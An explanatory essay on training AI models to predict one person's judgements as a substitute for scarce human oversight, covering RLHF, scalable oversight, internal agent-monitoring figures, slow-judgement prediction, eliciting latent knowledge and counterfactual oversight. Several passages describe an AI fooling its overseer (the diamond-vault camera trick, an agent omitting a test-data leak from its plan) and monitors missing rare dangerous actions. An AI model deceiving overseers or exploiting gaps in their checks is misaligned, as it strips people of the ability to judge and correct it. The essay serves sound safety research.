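# Predicting one person's judgements with AI as a substitute for human feedback and oversight

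## Why an overseer would want to predict a person's answers

An AI model can learn to predict how one particular person would answer questions of a familiar kind. For example, given manuscripts and an editor's past decisions on them, it can guess her decision on the next one. Such predictions are useful to people who train and supervise AI systems, because they rely on human judgements, which are slow and expensive to collect, while a prediction takes seconds. Where the predictions are good enough, they can replace the person's judgements, and the person can spend their time on the cases where they aren't.

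The model is the predictor, and the person whose answers it forecasts is the target person. The predictor only has to work within a narrow domain, meaning a bounded class of questions such as how good an experiment plan is. The overseer is whoever has the job of checking on an AI system, and is often also the target person.

Accuracy alone doesn't make a forecast a good substitute, because the person may be wrong and the forecast may not carry the person's authority. A predictor that matches an examiner perfectly will reproduce the examiner's mistakes. And if a manager never saw a request, it is at least odd to say that she approved it, even if everyone is sure that she would have.

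### How human judgement enters training

AI developers already rely heavily on predictions of human judgement, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* (2023) describes RLHF as training a program with a model of human preferences, which developers build from crowdworkers' judgements.

The procedure starts with the policy, which is the AI model whose behaviour the developers want to shape. The policy writes two answers to the same prompt, a human rater reads both, and the rater picks the better one. After collecting many such choices, the developers fit a second model to them, the reward model. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, r. In the standard version, the numbers translate into a forecast of the rater's choice like this:

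P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the two answers have equal scores, the forecast is 50%. If A scores one point higher, the forecast is 73%, and if A scores two points higher, it is 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores until the forecasts match the raters' actual choices as closely as possible.

Then the policy writes a fresh batch of answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm alters the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No human needs to read this batch. The raters' choices went into the reward model, and from there on the developers use its forecasts where they would otherwise have had to ask. (The policy can also learn to produce answers that score well and that people would dislike if they saw them. The usual word for this is over-optimisation.)

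### One person instead of a crowd

An ordinary reward model pools the choices of all the raters the developers hired, so it doesn't predict any particular rater's choices. Suppose that 70 of 100 raters prefer answer A and 30 prefer B. A pooled model does best by scoring A about 0.85 points higher than B, which the formula converts to a 70% forecast for A. That forecast is right for a rater drawn at random from the 100. But for any of the 30 who reliably prefer B, the model scores the wrong answer higher every time, and more data from the other 70 will only raise its forecast for A. A policy trained on these scores will tend towards A for everyone.

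The correct answer for a predictor of one target person is whatever that person would say. Such a predictor has to learn from far fewer examples than one trained on many raters, because a company can hire more raters but can collect only so many answers from one person. Anyone who uses it needs a reason to accept having less data.

Expertise is the most common reason to want a particular person's judgement. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of a software company, cites earlier research in which the ability to evaluate and debug AI-written code stays concentrated among experienced developers. A large crowd of less experienced raters is no substitute for one of them. Judging may also be getting harder for non-experts. Reviewers of academic papers used to treat clear prose as a sign of clear thought and a thorough description as a sign of a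 thorough method. *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) argues that generative AI has ended this correlation, because it produces competent prose for good and bad work alike. A judge who can no longer rely on the quality of the writing has to know the subject. If a person is chosen for their expertise, a forecast of their judgement is only as useful as that expertise.

Sometimes a particular person is responsible for a decision, because of their office or because the law requires a human to be involved. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) cites the European Union's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems. If a research lead signs for a computing budget, the relevant judgement is the lead's, not an average colleague's.

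The right answer to some questions depends entirely on the person, such as which of two draft letters sounds more like the sender, or how much detail she wants in a summary of her post. For these questions, a forecast is fully correct if it matches her considered wishes, whereas a pooled model predicts what other people would want.

### Oversight as a shortage of judgements

In AI safety, scalable oversight is the problem of telling whether an AI's action is good, using methods that still work when the AI is very capable. The usual example is an AI so far ahead of its overseers that they can't understand what it is doing. Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, agrees that this is part of the problem. But he thinks the more central case is an AI that takes a great many actions, each of which a human could eventually understand, but only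 with more time than the overseers can give it.

"Understand" has a modest meaning here. One reply to the post gives the example of a coding agent that adds a feature, runs some tests and submits the change. A reviewer who knows the codebase and the purpose of the change can work out how good it is and whether it creates a security hole, without knowing what the best possible change would have been.

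Shlegeris argues that because overseers have many actions to check and limited human labour, they in effect choose how much labour to spend on each action, and this amount determines how subtle a problem they can catch. Nobody sets it close to the labour available to the whole project, so a reviewer with ten minutes will miss a flaw that the entire staff could find in a month.

Shlegeris grants that the distinction disappears for a sufficiently subtle action, because an overseer who would need more than the whole project's budget to understand it is no better off than one who could never understand it. But he doesn't expect the first dangerous models to act that subtly. He thinks much of the risk comes from early models that are not much smarter than humans. Their harmful actions would be unlikely to survive the scrutiny of a whole project, but could well survive the scrutiny that overseers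 can routinely pay for. Cheaper judgements would help much less if the danger came from systems far beyond human comprehension.

Predicting a person's judgements relieves the shortage that Shlegeris describes, but it does not solve the problem of questions the person could not judge given any amount of time. If a person could reach a verdict in half an hour, the predictor has a verdict to forecast and past verdicts of the same kind to learn from. If no amount of time would be enough, even a perfect predictor would forecast only the person's confusion or confident mistake.

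Human verdicts can be slow as well as scarce. Shlegeris distinguishes low throughput, where the budget doesn't buy enough verdicts, from high latency, where the verdicts come too late. An agent that has to wait for a reviewer before a risky step sits idle, and some kinds of training work worse with delayed feedback. A predictor that answers in seconds would help with both.

Shlegeris also suggests that if larger models learn more from each example in reinforcement learning, the best way to train them might be to collect many fewer labels (his word for the verdicts that oversight produces) and spend much more on each. A developer who could train a policy on a few hundred careful verdicts from the real person would have less need for a predictor during training. Shlegeris leaves open whether larger models do learn more from each example, though one commenter pointed him to a paper that found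 larger reinforcement learning models to be more sample-efficient in a setting with several agents. Even if they do, predictors would still be useful, because the same efficiency ought to make them easier to train from a small number of verdicts, and agents already at work need each action checked however little data went into training them.

### The scale in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published data on its own operations in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint reported in *AI's role in building AI surging?* that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform, and that they made more than a billion decisions that month. One second is too short to learn much about a decision, but even spending that long on each of a billion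 decisions would take about 278,000 hours, or a month of full-time work for some 1,600 people.

Machines do almost all the checking. According to Mint, an automated monitor screens every action before it goes ahead, and in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A slower system reads the transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 cases a week reach a human. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* gives the flagging rate as one or two transcripts per thousand. That would imply 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which a human sees about one in every one to two million.

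These are the company's own figures, and they describe a search for dangerous behaviour. Somebody still has to judge whether a piece of work was good or worth doing, which usually takes longer. There is a hint that this kind of judgement limits progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data in the autumn. It estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, as Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). But METR warned that the speed-up might hold only for tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and not for messier ones. A shortage of human judgement could explain such a gap, but so could other things. Outsiders can do little to check METR's findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D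 Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a packaged code change that colleagues normally review before it is merged. By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer faced about twice as many requests. The median request had also grown from 35 lines to 61.

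The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from around 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment.

He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, so the data don't show that standards collapsed. They also warn that such measures miss many defects, and that a merge rate means little once review has become more lenient. The company was an unusually favourable place for AI tools, so other firms may have seen a smaller surge in changes. Still, its experience shows the realistic alternative to a predictor. When expert attention runs short, few organisations get careful human review of everything.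 Most get hurried approvals and a general-purpose AI reviewer not fitted to any particular person's standards.

Faster agents don't help with this and arguably make it worse. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, and connects this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process can speed up when one part stays slow. If review takes a fifth of the total time and everything else becomes instantaneous, the whole process gets only five times faster.

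### An invented example

Suppose a research lead grades plans for experiments out of 100. She needs 30 minutes to read a plan properly, check the controls and decide whether the result would be worth the computing time. Her group's agents write 2,000 plans a week. Grading them all would take 1,000 hours, or 25 people working full time. She can spare 20 hours a week, which is enough for 40 plans.

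She could tell the agents to write fewer plans, which would sometimes be sensible. She could spread her 20 hours over all 2,000 plans, at 36 seconds each. She could recruit colleagues to share the grading, but the grades would then reflect a pooled standard instead of her own. Or she could grade 40 plans carefully and use a predictor, trained on her past grades, to estimate the grades she would have given the other 1,960.

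Under the last arrangement she sees 2% of the plans, so in a year of fifty working weeks she grades as many plans as the agents write in one week. Her grades have to train the predictor, and they are also the only way to audit it, by asking her about a sample of cases it has already answered.

The group might use the forecasts only to rank the plans, then run the experiments at the top of the list. It might let the agents act on the forecasts directly, as in a counterfactual loop, where the system consults the person rarely and at random and otherwise acts on its prediction of what she would have said. Or it might reward the agents for writing plans with high forecast grades. The predictor is then a predicted judge, in the position of the reward model in RLHF, except that each of its 1,960 weekly grades is meant to be the one she would have given.

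## The quick answer, the considered answer and the true answer

"The grade she would have given" can mean several things. The research lead might give a plan one grade at a glance, another after half an hour's thought, and a third if she knew everything the agent knew when it wrote the plan. Whoever builds the predictor has to pick one of these grades as its target, because the choice determines which examples the predictor should learn from and what counts as a mistake.

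### Four answers to one question

Suppose an agent has tried a new training method in a pilot run, and the method beat the old one by four points on a test. The agent now proposes a full-scale experiment, and the lead has to say how likely the gain is to hold up.

After ten seconds she gives her quick answer of 80%, because the plan is clear and four points is a lot. She then spends half an hour on the plan, notices that the agent ran the pilot only once, looks up how much such results usually vary between runs, and lowers her estimate to 55%, which is her considered answer.

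The agent also knows that some of the test questions were in the new method's training data, but it left this out of the plan. The method may have done well by memorising those questions. If the lead knew about the leak, she would say 10%, which is her informed answer. Spending longer on the plan wouldn't get her there, because nothing in the plan reveals the leak.

The group runs the experiment anyway, with a clean test, and the gain holds up. The leak had affected only a few questions, and the method was good. So the true answer was yes, and her informed answer was further from it than her quick answer. Her informed answer of 10% was reasonable on that evidence, but it is still a different target from the truth.

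A developer can collect quick and considered answers by asking the person for them, and can sometimes learn the true answer later by running an experiment. Informed answers are the hardest to get, because somebody has to find out what the policy knows and then tell the person. Some questions don't have all four kinds of answer. On a matter of taste, for example, there may be no true answer beyond the person's considered one.

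A "considered" answer may follow half an hour with a search engine or a week of discussion with colleagues, and a person may change their mind again after acting on it. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which a browser extension asked people to rate a chatbot conversation just after it ended. If the extension later detected a related event, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel, it asked whether they would now rate the conversation differently. Over two weeks, eight participants produced 182 conversations, 71 of them with a follow-up. The two sets of ratings differed most on trust and relevance, and most changes in trust were downward. Participants attributed the changes to checking outside sources or reconsidering their options, and not just to the passing of time.

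This is weak evidence. The sample was tiny, the result for trust had a p-value of 0.045, and the extension asked about six qualities. If the researchers tested all six, there was roughly a one in four chance of getting at least one result that strong by luck. But the effect is in the expected direction, and it matters for RLHF because raters normally judge an answer before anyone has relied on it.

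### Cheap answers as evidence about expensive ones

If it takes five hours to check the facts in a recorded lecture, nobody is going to collect a million such checks. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, tried to get round this by collecting a few considered answers and a lot of quick ones, and training a model on both to forecast the considered ones. (They call them slow and fast judgements.)

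A model can predict a person's considered answers from their quick ones only if the quick answers carry information about the considered ones. Evans and colleagues compare human thinking to an "anytime" algorithm, which can give an answer whenever it is stopped and usually gives a better one if it runs longer. A doctor's guess after 30 seconds will sometimes match the diagnosis after a full examination. Extra time also won't change someone's answer much if the question is very easy or far too hard for them. A model that can recognise such questions can use the quick answer as its prediction of the considered one, with little adjustment.

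Other people's answers are useful too. Film services have long used collaborative filtering, which predicts how a customer would rate a film from the ratings of customers with similar taste. Forecasting a considered answer is a similar problem, with questions in place of films and thinking time as an extra variable.

AI safety was another motive for the project. One proposal for keeping advanced AI under control is to build systems that decide as a human would at every step, and Evans and colleagues think this is promising only if the systems imitate careful decisions. They worked with the research organisation Ought, whose *Predicting Slow Judgments* connects the project with iterated distillation and amplification. This scheme repeatedly trains fast models to predict the judgements of people who have more and more help.

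In *Predicting Slow Judgment*, slides for a 2017 workshop, Evans gives two reasons for training a model to predict a person's judgements rather than the truth. First, the judgements he ultimately cares about depend on preferences, which aren't true or false. Second, the supposedly true labels in his data on political statements were expert judgements, some of them wrong, so on that task "the truth" means the considered answer of somebody better qualified.

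### The Fermi and Politifact tasks

Evans and colleagues designed two tasks on which thinking for longer should help. In the Fermi task, participants made comparisons that called for a rough estimate, such as whether the driving distance from London to Amsterdam is less than 371 miles. Some were harder, such as whether the population of Moscow, multiplied by the angle in degrees between the hands of a clock at 1.45, is less than 15 million. Participants could not look anything up. In the Politifact task, they judged whether a statement by an American politician or journalist was true, and they could search the web. The correct answers came from the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

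Participants answered each question three times, each time giving the probability that a statement was true. For a Fermi question, they had 15 seconds for a first answer, then another 60 seconds to change it, then another 180. For a Politifact question, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. Participants could stop early, so some "slow" answers took less than half a minute.

A pilot with paid online workers, which used different time limits, gives some idea of how extra time affects people's answers. According to Evans, the quickest answers to the Fermi questions were 59% accurate and the slowest were 79% accurate, while a constant guess would have scored 51%. On Politifact, accuracy rose from 56% to 65%, compared with 52% for a constant guess. People didn't often move from one side of 50% to the other. On Politifact they did so in 12% of cases at the second stage, 11% at the third and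 5% at the fourth.

They also became much more confident with time, and on Politifact they became overconfident. Under squared error, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, their Politifact answers tended to get worse the longer they had. So a considered answer isn't always closer to the truth than a quick one, even when the person spent the extra time on research.

For the main study, Evans and colleagues switched to volunteers from social media who wanted to improve their skill with probabilities, because they had struggled to find a payment scheme that would stop paid workers from looking up the Fermi answers or entering 50% every time. They collected about 25,000 judgements from more than 800 people. The Fermi part had 18,577 judgements by 619 people on 2,379 questions, and the Politifact part had 7,974 by 594 people on 1,769 statements. In both, the median participant answered only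 five questions.

### What the algorithms had to forecast

Evans and colleagues write h(q, u, t) for the probability that person u gives to question q at stage t, where t is 0 for the fast answer, 1 for the medium one and 2 for the slow one. A forecast of the same quantity has a hat, ĥ(q, u, t). The algorithms could learn from answers at all three stages, but the test counted only the slow ones. The score was the mean squared error over the set T of question-and-person pairs held back for testing:

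(1/|T|) × Σ [h(q, u, 2) − ĥ(q, u, 2)]²

If someone's final answer is 90% and the algorithm forecast 60%, the squared error is 0.3², or 0.09. The formula doesn't include the correct answer to the question, so an algorithm that accurately forecasts someone's mistake gets full credit.

For each pair in the test, the researchers removed the person's medium answer to that question from the training data. They also removed the fast answer with a probability of 80%, so the algorithms usually made their predictions without the person's first guess.

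To imitate a project that can afford few slow answers, they also trained the algorithms with most of the slow answers hidden, keeping 10% of them in one version and 3% in another. These are the errors that Evans and colleagues report, where lower is better:

| Method | Fermi, all slow answers kept | Fermi, 10% kept | Fermi, 3% kept | Politifact, all kept | Politifact, 10% kept | Politifact, 3% kept |
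|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Bayesian regression | 0.098 | 0.107 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
| Collaborative filtering, matrix factorisation | 0.102 | 0.113 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
| Collaborative filtering, nearest neighbours | 0.115 | 0.125 | 0.134 | 0.127 | 0.130 | 0.133 |
| Neural collaborative filtering | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.131 | 0.129 |
| Linear neural collaborative filtering | 0.137 | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.131 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
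| Always 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| The correct answer, with full confidence | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
| People's usual answer, given the correct one | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

The gains are small. Always forecasting 50% on the Fermi questions gives a mean squared error of 0.138, and the best method reduced this to 0.098. In percentage points, the typical miss fell from about 37 to 31 on the Fermi questions and from 37 to 35 on Politifact.

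The method in the second-last row had access to the correct answers and forecast that everyone would give them with full confidence. It did far worse than forecasting 50% every time, because people were often unsure and sometimes wrong. Access to the correct answers helped when it was combined with information about how people tend to respond. On Politifact, forecasting people's usual answer to true statements for every true statement, and their usual answer to false statements for every false one, beat every real algorithm.

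With all but 3% of the slow answers hidden, the best algorithm kept about two thirds of its advantage over the constant guess on both tasks. This is roughly the result one would hope for if fast answers can stand in for slow ones, but it could also arise because the fast and slow answers in this dataset were largely similar.

### The best method didn't know who was answering

Hierarchical regression, which performed best on the full data, pools everyone's answers to a question and fits a line to how those answers change as people get more time. It does not use information about who gave which answer, so it makes the same forecast for everyone on a given question.

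So even if the experiment shows that considered answers can be forecast, it doesn't show that a particular person's can. Its most successful method ignores who is answering, as a pooled reward model does. The matrix factorisation method did use people's identities, and it did slightly worse with all the data and slightly better on Fermi with 3% of the slow answers.

The same method also doesn't use the wording of the question. It needs other people's answers to a question to forecast one person's answer, so it can't forecast answers to new questions. It would be useless to the research lead, who wants forecasts for 1,960 plans that no human has graded.

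Individuals may still be predictable, because this data offered little chance to learn about any one of them. The median was only five questions per person. The tasks also left little room for individuality, since everyone was trying to state the same facts and could differ only in knowledge, skill and caution. Evans and colleagues couldn't rule out that the best two thirds of participants were equally accurate. Asking which experiments are worth running would have left more room, because people who agreed on every fact could still have given different answers.

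### What the researchers thought had gone wrong

Evans and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset "turned out to be problematic" and was unlikely to make a good testing ground. They wanted fast answers that were informative about the slow ones but not nearly identical to them, and the differences were smaller than they had hoped. They suggest choosing tasks that need more research, where each bit of extra work makes the answer slightly better, so that people have a reason to keep going.

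They also couldn't tell differences between people from noise. Some noise is inevitable because people aren't fully self-consistent and may answer the same question differently a second time, but practice questions and clearer wording would have reduced it. More answers per person would also have helped. Each answer carried little information. People picked from 20 probability levels, were nearly certain about the easy questions and close to 50% on the hard ones, and seldom favoured the wrong answer. For true statements, their slow answers mostly fell between 60% and 100%. A written review, or a rating on a long scale, would reveal more about the person but would be harder to predict.

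Finally, the algorithms couldn't use the questions themselves. Each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, and the language models the researchers tried overfitted, memorising the small training set and doing poorly on anything else. Evans and colleagues thought a dataset of millions of questions, mostly with quick answers, might solve this.

They had begun a third task, closer to what an overseer needs, in which researchers judged how useful a machine learning paper was for their own work rather than whether a conference should accept it. Too few volunteers took part for the results to be usable, and Ought has since discontinued the website that collected the data.

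Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with a current language model, although the project's public code repository, *Predicting Slow Judgments*, includes the questions and answers. The most similar study is probably *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), which uses crowd workers' judgements to predict the verdicts of professional fact-checkers, including PolitiFact's. It found that combining several kinds of information from the workers, including records of their web searches, helped. But it does not predict what the workers themselves would say after more thought.

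Repeating the study today would remove one of the 2018 obstacles, since current models can read the questions and draw on a lot of information about their subjects. But better factual knowledge might not help much by itself. The last row of the table shows roughly how useful factual knowledge is without any knowledge of the person, and on Fermi that row did worse than the pooled regression. PolitiFact's verdicts are also on the web, so a model may reproduce them from its training data. And five answers per person would still be too few to learn how participants differ. It would be better to collect a new dataset, with hundreds of answers each from a few people on questions of judgement.

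### A perfect forecast of a deceived person

Extra time could help the 2018 participants because they either knew the relevant facts or could find them on the web. More time wouldn't have helped the research lead find the leak. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), considers a more extreme case, in which an AI can do things that its overseers have no way of detecting.

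"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a vault that holds a diamond and is run by an AI, with machinery too complicated for the owner to follow. The AI can predict what the vault's camera will show for any sequence of actions. The owner can watch these predicted videos and judge whether the result looks good. A second model can learn to predict her judgements, and the AI can then search for actions that lead to videos she would like. This second model is effectively a predicted judge.

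Now suppose that the search finds a sequence in which a thief puts a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, then takes the diamond. The owner watches the video and says that the diamond is safe. She would say the same after a week of study, because the video contains no sign of the theft. A perfect predictor of her answers will therefore predict that answer, and the search will treat the sequence as a success. Making the predictor more accurate doesn't help, because it is already right about what she would say.

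Adding cameras would help up to a point, and Christiano and colleagues think it sensible. But they don't want to rely on staying ahead of a system that keeps searching for plans that look good on camera. They would prefer to use what the AI already knows. To predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond, the AI must in some form have worked out that a screen will be in front of the camera. This is the latent knowledge of the title. If the owner could ask whether the diamond is still there and get an honest answer, she could reject the plan without understanding how the trick worked.

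So they consider training a reporter, an extra component that has access to the AI's internal computations and answers questions about them. The natural way to train it is on easy cases, where people can tell what happened and supply the right answers. The hope is that it will keep answering correctly in cases people can't follow.

Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. The direct translator puts the AI's picture of what is happening into human terms. The human simulator works out what the video will show and then answers as a human who watched it would. Both answer yes when the diamond is really there, but when the thief has put up the screen, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator still answers yes. In Christiano and colleagues' words, the translator gives what the human "should believe" and the simulator what the human "would believe".

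The easy cases can't distinguish the human simulator from the direct translator, because in those cases what people would believe is true. If the people who label the training data make any mistakes, the human simulator fits the labels better, because only it reproduces those mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues treat a human simulator as the result of a failed attempt to build an honest reporter. A predictor of a target person is a human simulator by design. It can forecast her considered answer perfectly and still be no help with her informed answer. The two answers differ whenever the policy knows something relevant that she doesn't, and training the predictor on more of her ordinary verdicts won't remove the difference.

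### Attempts to rule out the human simulator

Christiano and colleagues first try to fix the training data. One idea is to let a person operate the vault, try to fool other people who are watching, and then label the result, since whoever planned a trick knows what happened. Suppose a human could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera software. The operator exploits one of them, while the observers think of only three others and see nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observers will now make errors in training, but one that imitates a human thorough enough to check for all hundred weaknesses will make none. That reporter will fail later, when the AI uses some fact about transistors that no human knows.

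AI assistants could also help people learn more about the world, so that fewer tricks are beyond their understanding. Christiano and colleagues reply that a neural network might learn some things with far fewer resources than people would need to learn them through anything like ordinary science, even with assistants. If so, the people who label the data still couldn't recognise some tricks unless the developers put far more resources into explaining the system than into training it.

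In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better ideas. Its *ELK prize results* describes 197 proposals, of which 32 won between $5,000 and $20,000. Some try to detect the human simulator by the model of human thinking it has to contain. Training could penalise any reporter that another system can easily turn into a predictor of human behaviour. The counterexample is a simulator whose workings are too scrambled for another system to reuse. If translating honestly is hard enough, even this scrambled simulator could be simpler than the honest reporter, and so easier for training to find.

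Another proposal is to penalise reporters whose answers jump suddenly between similar cases. In one series of imagined attempts, the thief's screen goes up faster each time, until at the tenth it goes up between two frames of the video. Hardly anything in the vault differs between the ninth attempt and the tenth, so an honest reporter's answers barely change. The human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe", because the tenth attempt is the first that a viewer would miss. ARC objects that the AI's internal picture of the world may also change abruptly. If it stores facts as something like sentences, a small change such as adding the word "not" can make a sentence describe a very different world.

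A simpler test might work, but only if a developer can find two signals inside a model, one for what a human would say and one for the model's own conclusion. The developer could tell them apart using questions on which people have no opinion, because the human signal should be near 50% on those questions while the other is confident. The developer could then rely on the second signal when people are confident and wrong.

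People who give more weight to worst cases will find this more worrying. Christiano and colleagues reject a strategy as soon as they can describe a plausible situation in which it fails, because they want methods that will keep working however capable AI becomes. Their counterexamples show that none of the strategies is guaranteed to work, but not how often training would produce a human simulator.

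The research lead is also better placed than the vault's owner. She could understand the leak in a minute if anyone mentioned it, and she could find it herself by comparing the training data with the test. Much of what agents know and overseers don't is probably like this. Giving her the agent's logs along with its plan would bring her considered answer closer to her informed one, and a predictor trained on these better answers would improve too. This wouldn't work if she couldn't follow the relevant facts even with the logs.

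### Separating what a person believes from what they want

Another way to use a deceived person's verdict is to work out why they gave it. The vault's owner approves of the video with the screen because she likes having a diamond and thinks she still has one, so her approval doesn't show that she likes theft. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose to model the evaluator's beliefs about what the AI did and use them to interpret the evaluator's feedback. They don't present this as an answer to Christiano and colleagues, but it deals with the same gap between what someone believes and what is true.

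In slightly simplified notation, let x be one episode of the AI's behaviour. A list of numbers λ(x) gives the features that the episode really has, such as whether the diamond is still there. A second list, ε(x), gives the features that the evaluator believes it has, after seeing whatever she gets to see. Her values are a list of weights r, one for each feature. What the episode is really worth to her, and the score she actually gives it, are then

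true value: G(x) = λ(x) · r

score given: F(x) = ε(x) · r

where the dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. Ordinary reward learning treats F as if it were G. If the developers know ε, they can instead use the scores to work out r, and then apply r to the real features.

This invented example has two features: whether the diamond is there and whether anyone has tampered with the camera. The developers don't know the owner's weights, which are +10 for the diamond and −5 for tampering.

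| Episode | What happened | What she believes | Score she gives | True value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The thief gives up | Diamond there, no tampering | The same | 10 | 10 |
| The thief walks out in plain view | Diamond gone, no tampering | The same | 0 | 0 |
| The thief uses the screen | Diamond gone, tampering | Diamond there, no tampering | 10 | −5 |
| A clumsy attempt on the camera fails | Diamond there, tampering | The same | 5 | 5 |

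A reward model fitted directly to her scores learns that using the screen is worth 10. With the belief model, the developers can infer from the first episode that a diamond is worth 10 to her. They can infer from the clumsy attempt that tampering is worth −5, since it lowered her score from 10 to 5. Together, these give the episode with the screen its correct value of −5, even though it fooled her completely.

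This would fail without the clumsy attempt. In the other three episodes she never believes that anyone has tampered, so her scores would be the same whatever she thought of tampering. The developers would know that the screen episode doesn't earn her the 10 points for a diamond, but not how much she minds the tampering. Lang and Forré call what the feedback leaves open its ambiguity. They call a belief model complete when there is no ambiguity, meaning that every change to the weights that leaves all her scores the same also leaves all the true values the same. She can therefore miss some deceptions, as long as her beliefs vary enough across the episodes to reveal every value that makes a difference.

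An incorrect belief model can lead the developers to the wrong conclusion about her values. Suppose they have only the first three episodes and wrongly assume that she noticed the screen. They will then think she gave 10 points to an episode in which she knew that the diamond was gone and that someone had interfered with the camera. The only explanation that fits is that she values tampering at +10.

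Nobody will ever have an exact description of the features in somebody's head, so Lang and Forré relax the requirement. They let the developers use a richer model with more features, λ′ and ε′, as long as it covers the person's own. This means that there is a single fixed rule, a table of numbers M, that turns the richer features into hers, both for what happened and for what she believes:

λ(x) = M λ′(x) and ε(x) = M ε′(x)

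Her one feature for "the diamond is there" might be a sum of many finer features about what is at each point in the vault. Lang and Forré prove that if the richer model covers hers and is also complete, the developers can recover the true values from her scores without knowing M. This works because the fixed rule ensures that some set of weights on the richer features reproduces both her scores and the true values. Completeness then guarantees that any other weights that fit her scores give the same true values.

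The two conditions are in tension. Adding features makes the model more likely to cover hers, but each one adds a weight that must be determined from her scores, which makes completeness harder to achieve.

Lang and Forré suggest a practical version that builds the covering model from a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data. They hope its features are rich enough to include whatever the person has in mind, but they haven't tested this. Nobody would have to find out which internal feature stands for the diamond, because fitting the scores would assign the weights. But the foundation model would have to use the same features to represent both what really happened and what this person would wrongly believe. If its features leave out the screen, or if its account of her beliefs is wrong, the method will have the same error.

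Of the four targets, an ordinary predictor forecasts F, the score the person would give. Lang and Forré split that forecast into beliefs and values, then replace the beliefs with better ones to estimate the informed answer. This estimate can be only as good as the knowledge that replaces the person's own. In the case of the leaked test questions, a perfect belief model using everything the agent knew would have given the lead's 10%, and the group would have cancelled an experiment that was going to succeed.

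## Acting on what a person would have said

A system that can forecast the research lead's grades still needs a rule for using its forecasts. The boldest rule is to treat each forecast as her answer and act on it. Paul Christiano proposed a way to do this in the Arbital post *Human in counterfactual loop*.

Christiano starts from three familiar arrangements for a machine that trades assets or runs heavy equipment. The machine can work unsupervised, do only what a human tells it to, or act by itself while a human watches and overrides it if necessary. He adds a fourth, the counterfactual loop, in which the machine does what it predicts a human would have told it to do, and rarely asks.

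### The biased coin

Each time the system needs feedback on a decision, it goes through these steps:

1. It flips a biased coin that comes up heads very rarely, say 0.001% of the time.
2. On heads, it sends the human the decision and the relevant context. On tails, it asks nobody.
3. Either way, it predicts what the human would eventually say if the coin came up heads.
4. It uses this prediction as if the human had really said it.

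The system doesn't wait for the human's answer, even when the coin comes up heads. Her answer can arrive hours or weeks later, too late to affect that decision but in time to improve future forecasts.

Anthropic's agents made about a billion decisions in a month. Sending a random 0.001% of them to a human would have meant 10,000 reviews. At half an hour each, that is a month of full-time work for about 30 people. The research lead can read 40 of her group's 2,000 weekly plans, so a random 2% could be sent to her.

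It isn't obvious how to check a prediction of what she would have said, because it seems to be about a world that doesn't exist. The coin solves this problem. As long as the predictor can't predict how the coin will land, it only has to forecast what she will say if the coin lands heads. This is an ordinary conditional prediction, like forecasting whether a match will go ahead if it rains. Since the coin sometimes lands heads, the forecasts can be checked against her real answers.

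The coin also makes those checks representative, as Christiano explains in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, another Arbital post. Developers normally label some examples, train a system on them and then put it to work. The system may then fail because the world has changed, or because it learned a pattern that held only by coincidence in the examples. With counterfactual oversight, any decision can become a training example, and the system doesn't learn whether a decision will be used this way until after making it. If the system can't predict which decisions a human will check, it can't treat them differently from the rest. Christiano regards this as a model of the extreme case, and expects that something less strict that takes fewer resources will usually be enough.

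The guarantee is weaker for rare disasters. Suppose one plan in 2,000 is dangerous in a way the lead would notice but the predictor doesn't. If she reads 2% of the plans, she would come across such a plan about once a year, and by then the agents would have gone ahead with around 50.

### Why anyone still has to be asked

Christiano consults the real person mainly to give the predictor a definite event to predict. A better predictor might not need such an event and could forecast what someone would say if the developers had trained them as an overseer, even though they never did.

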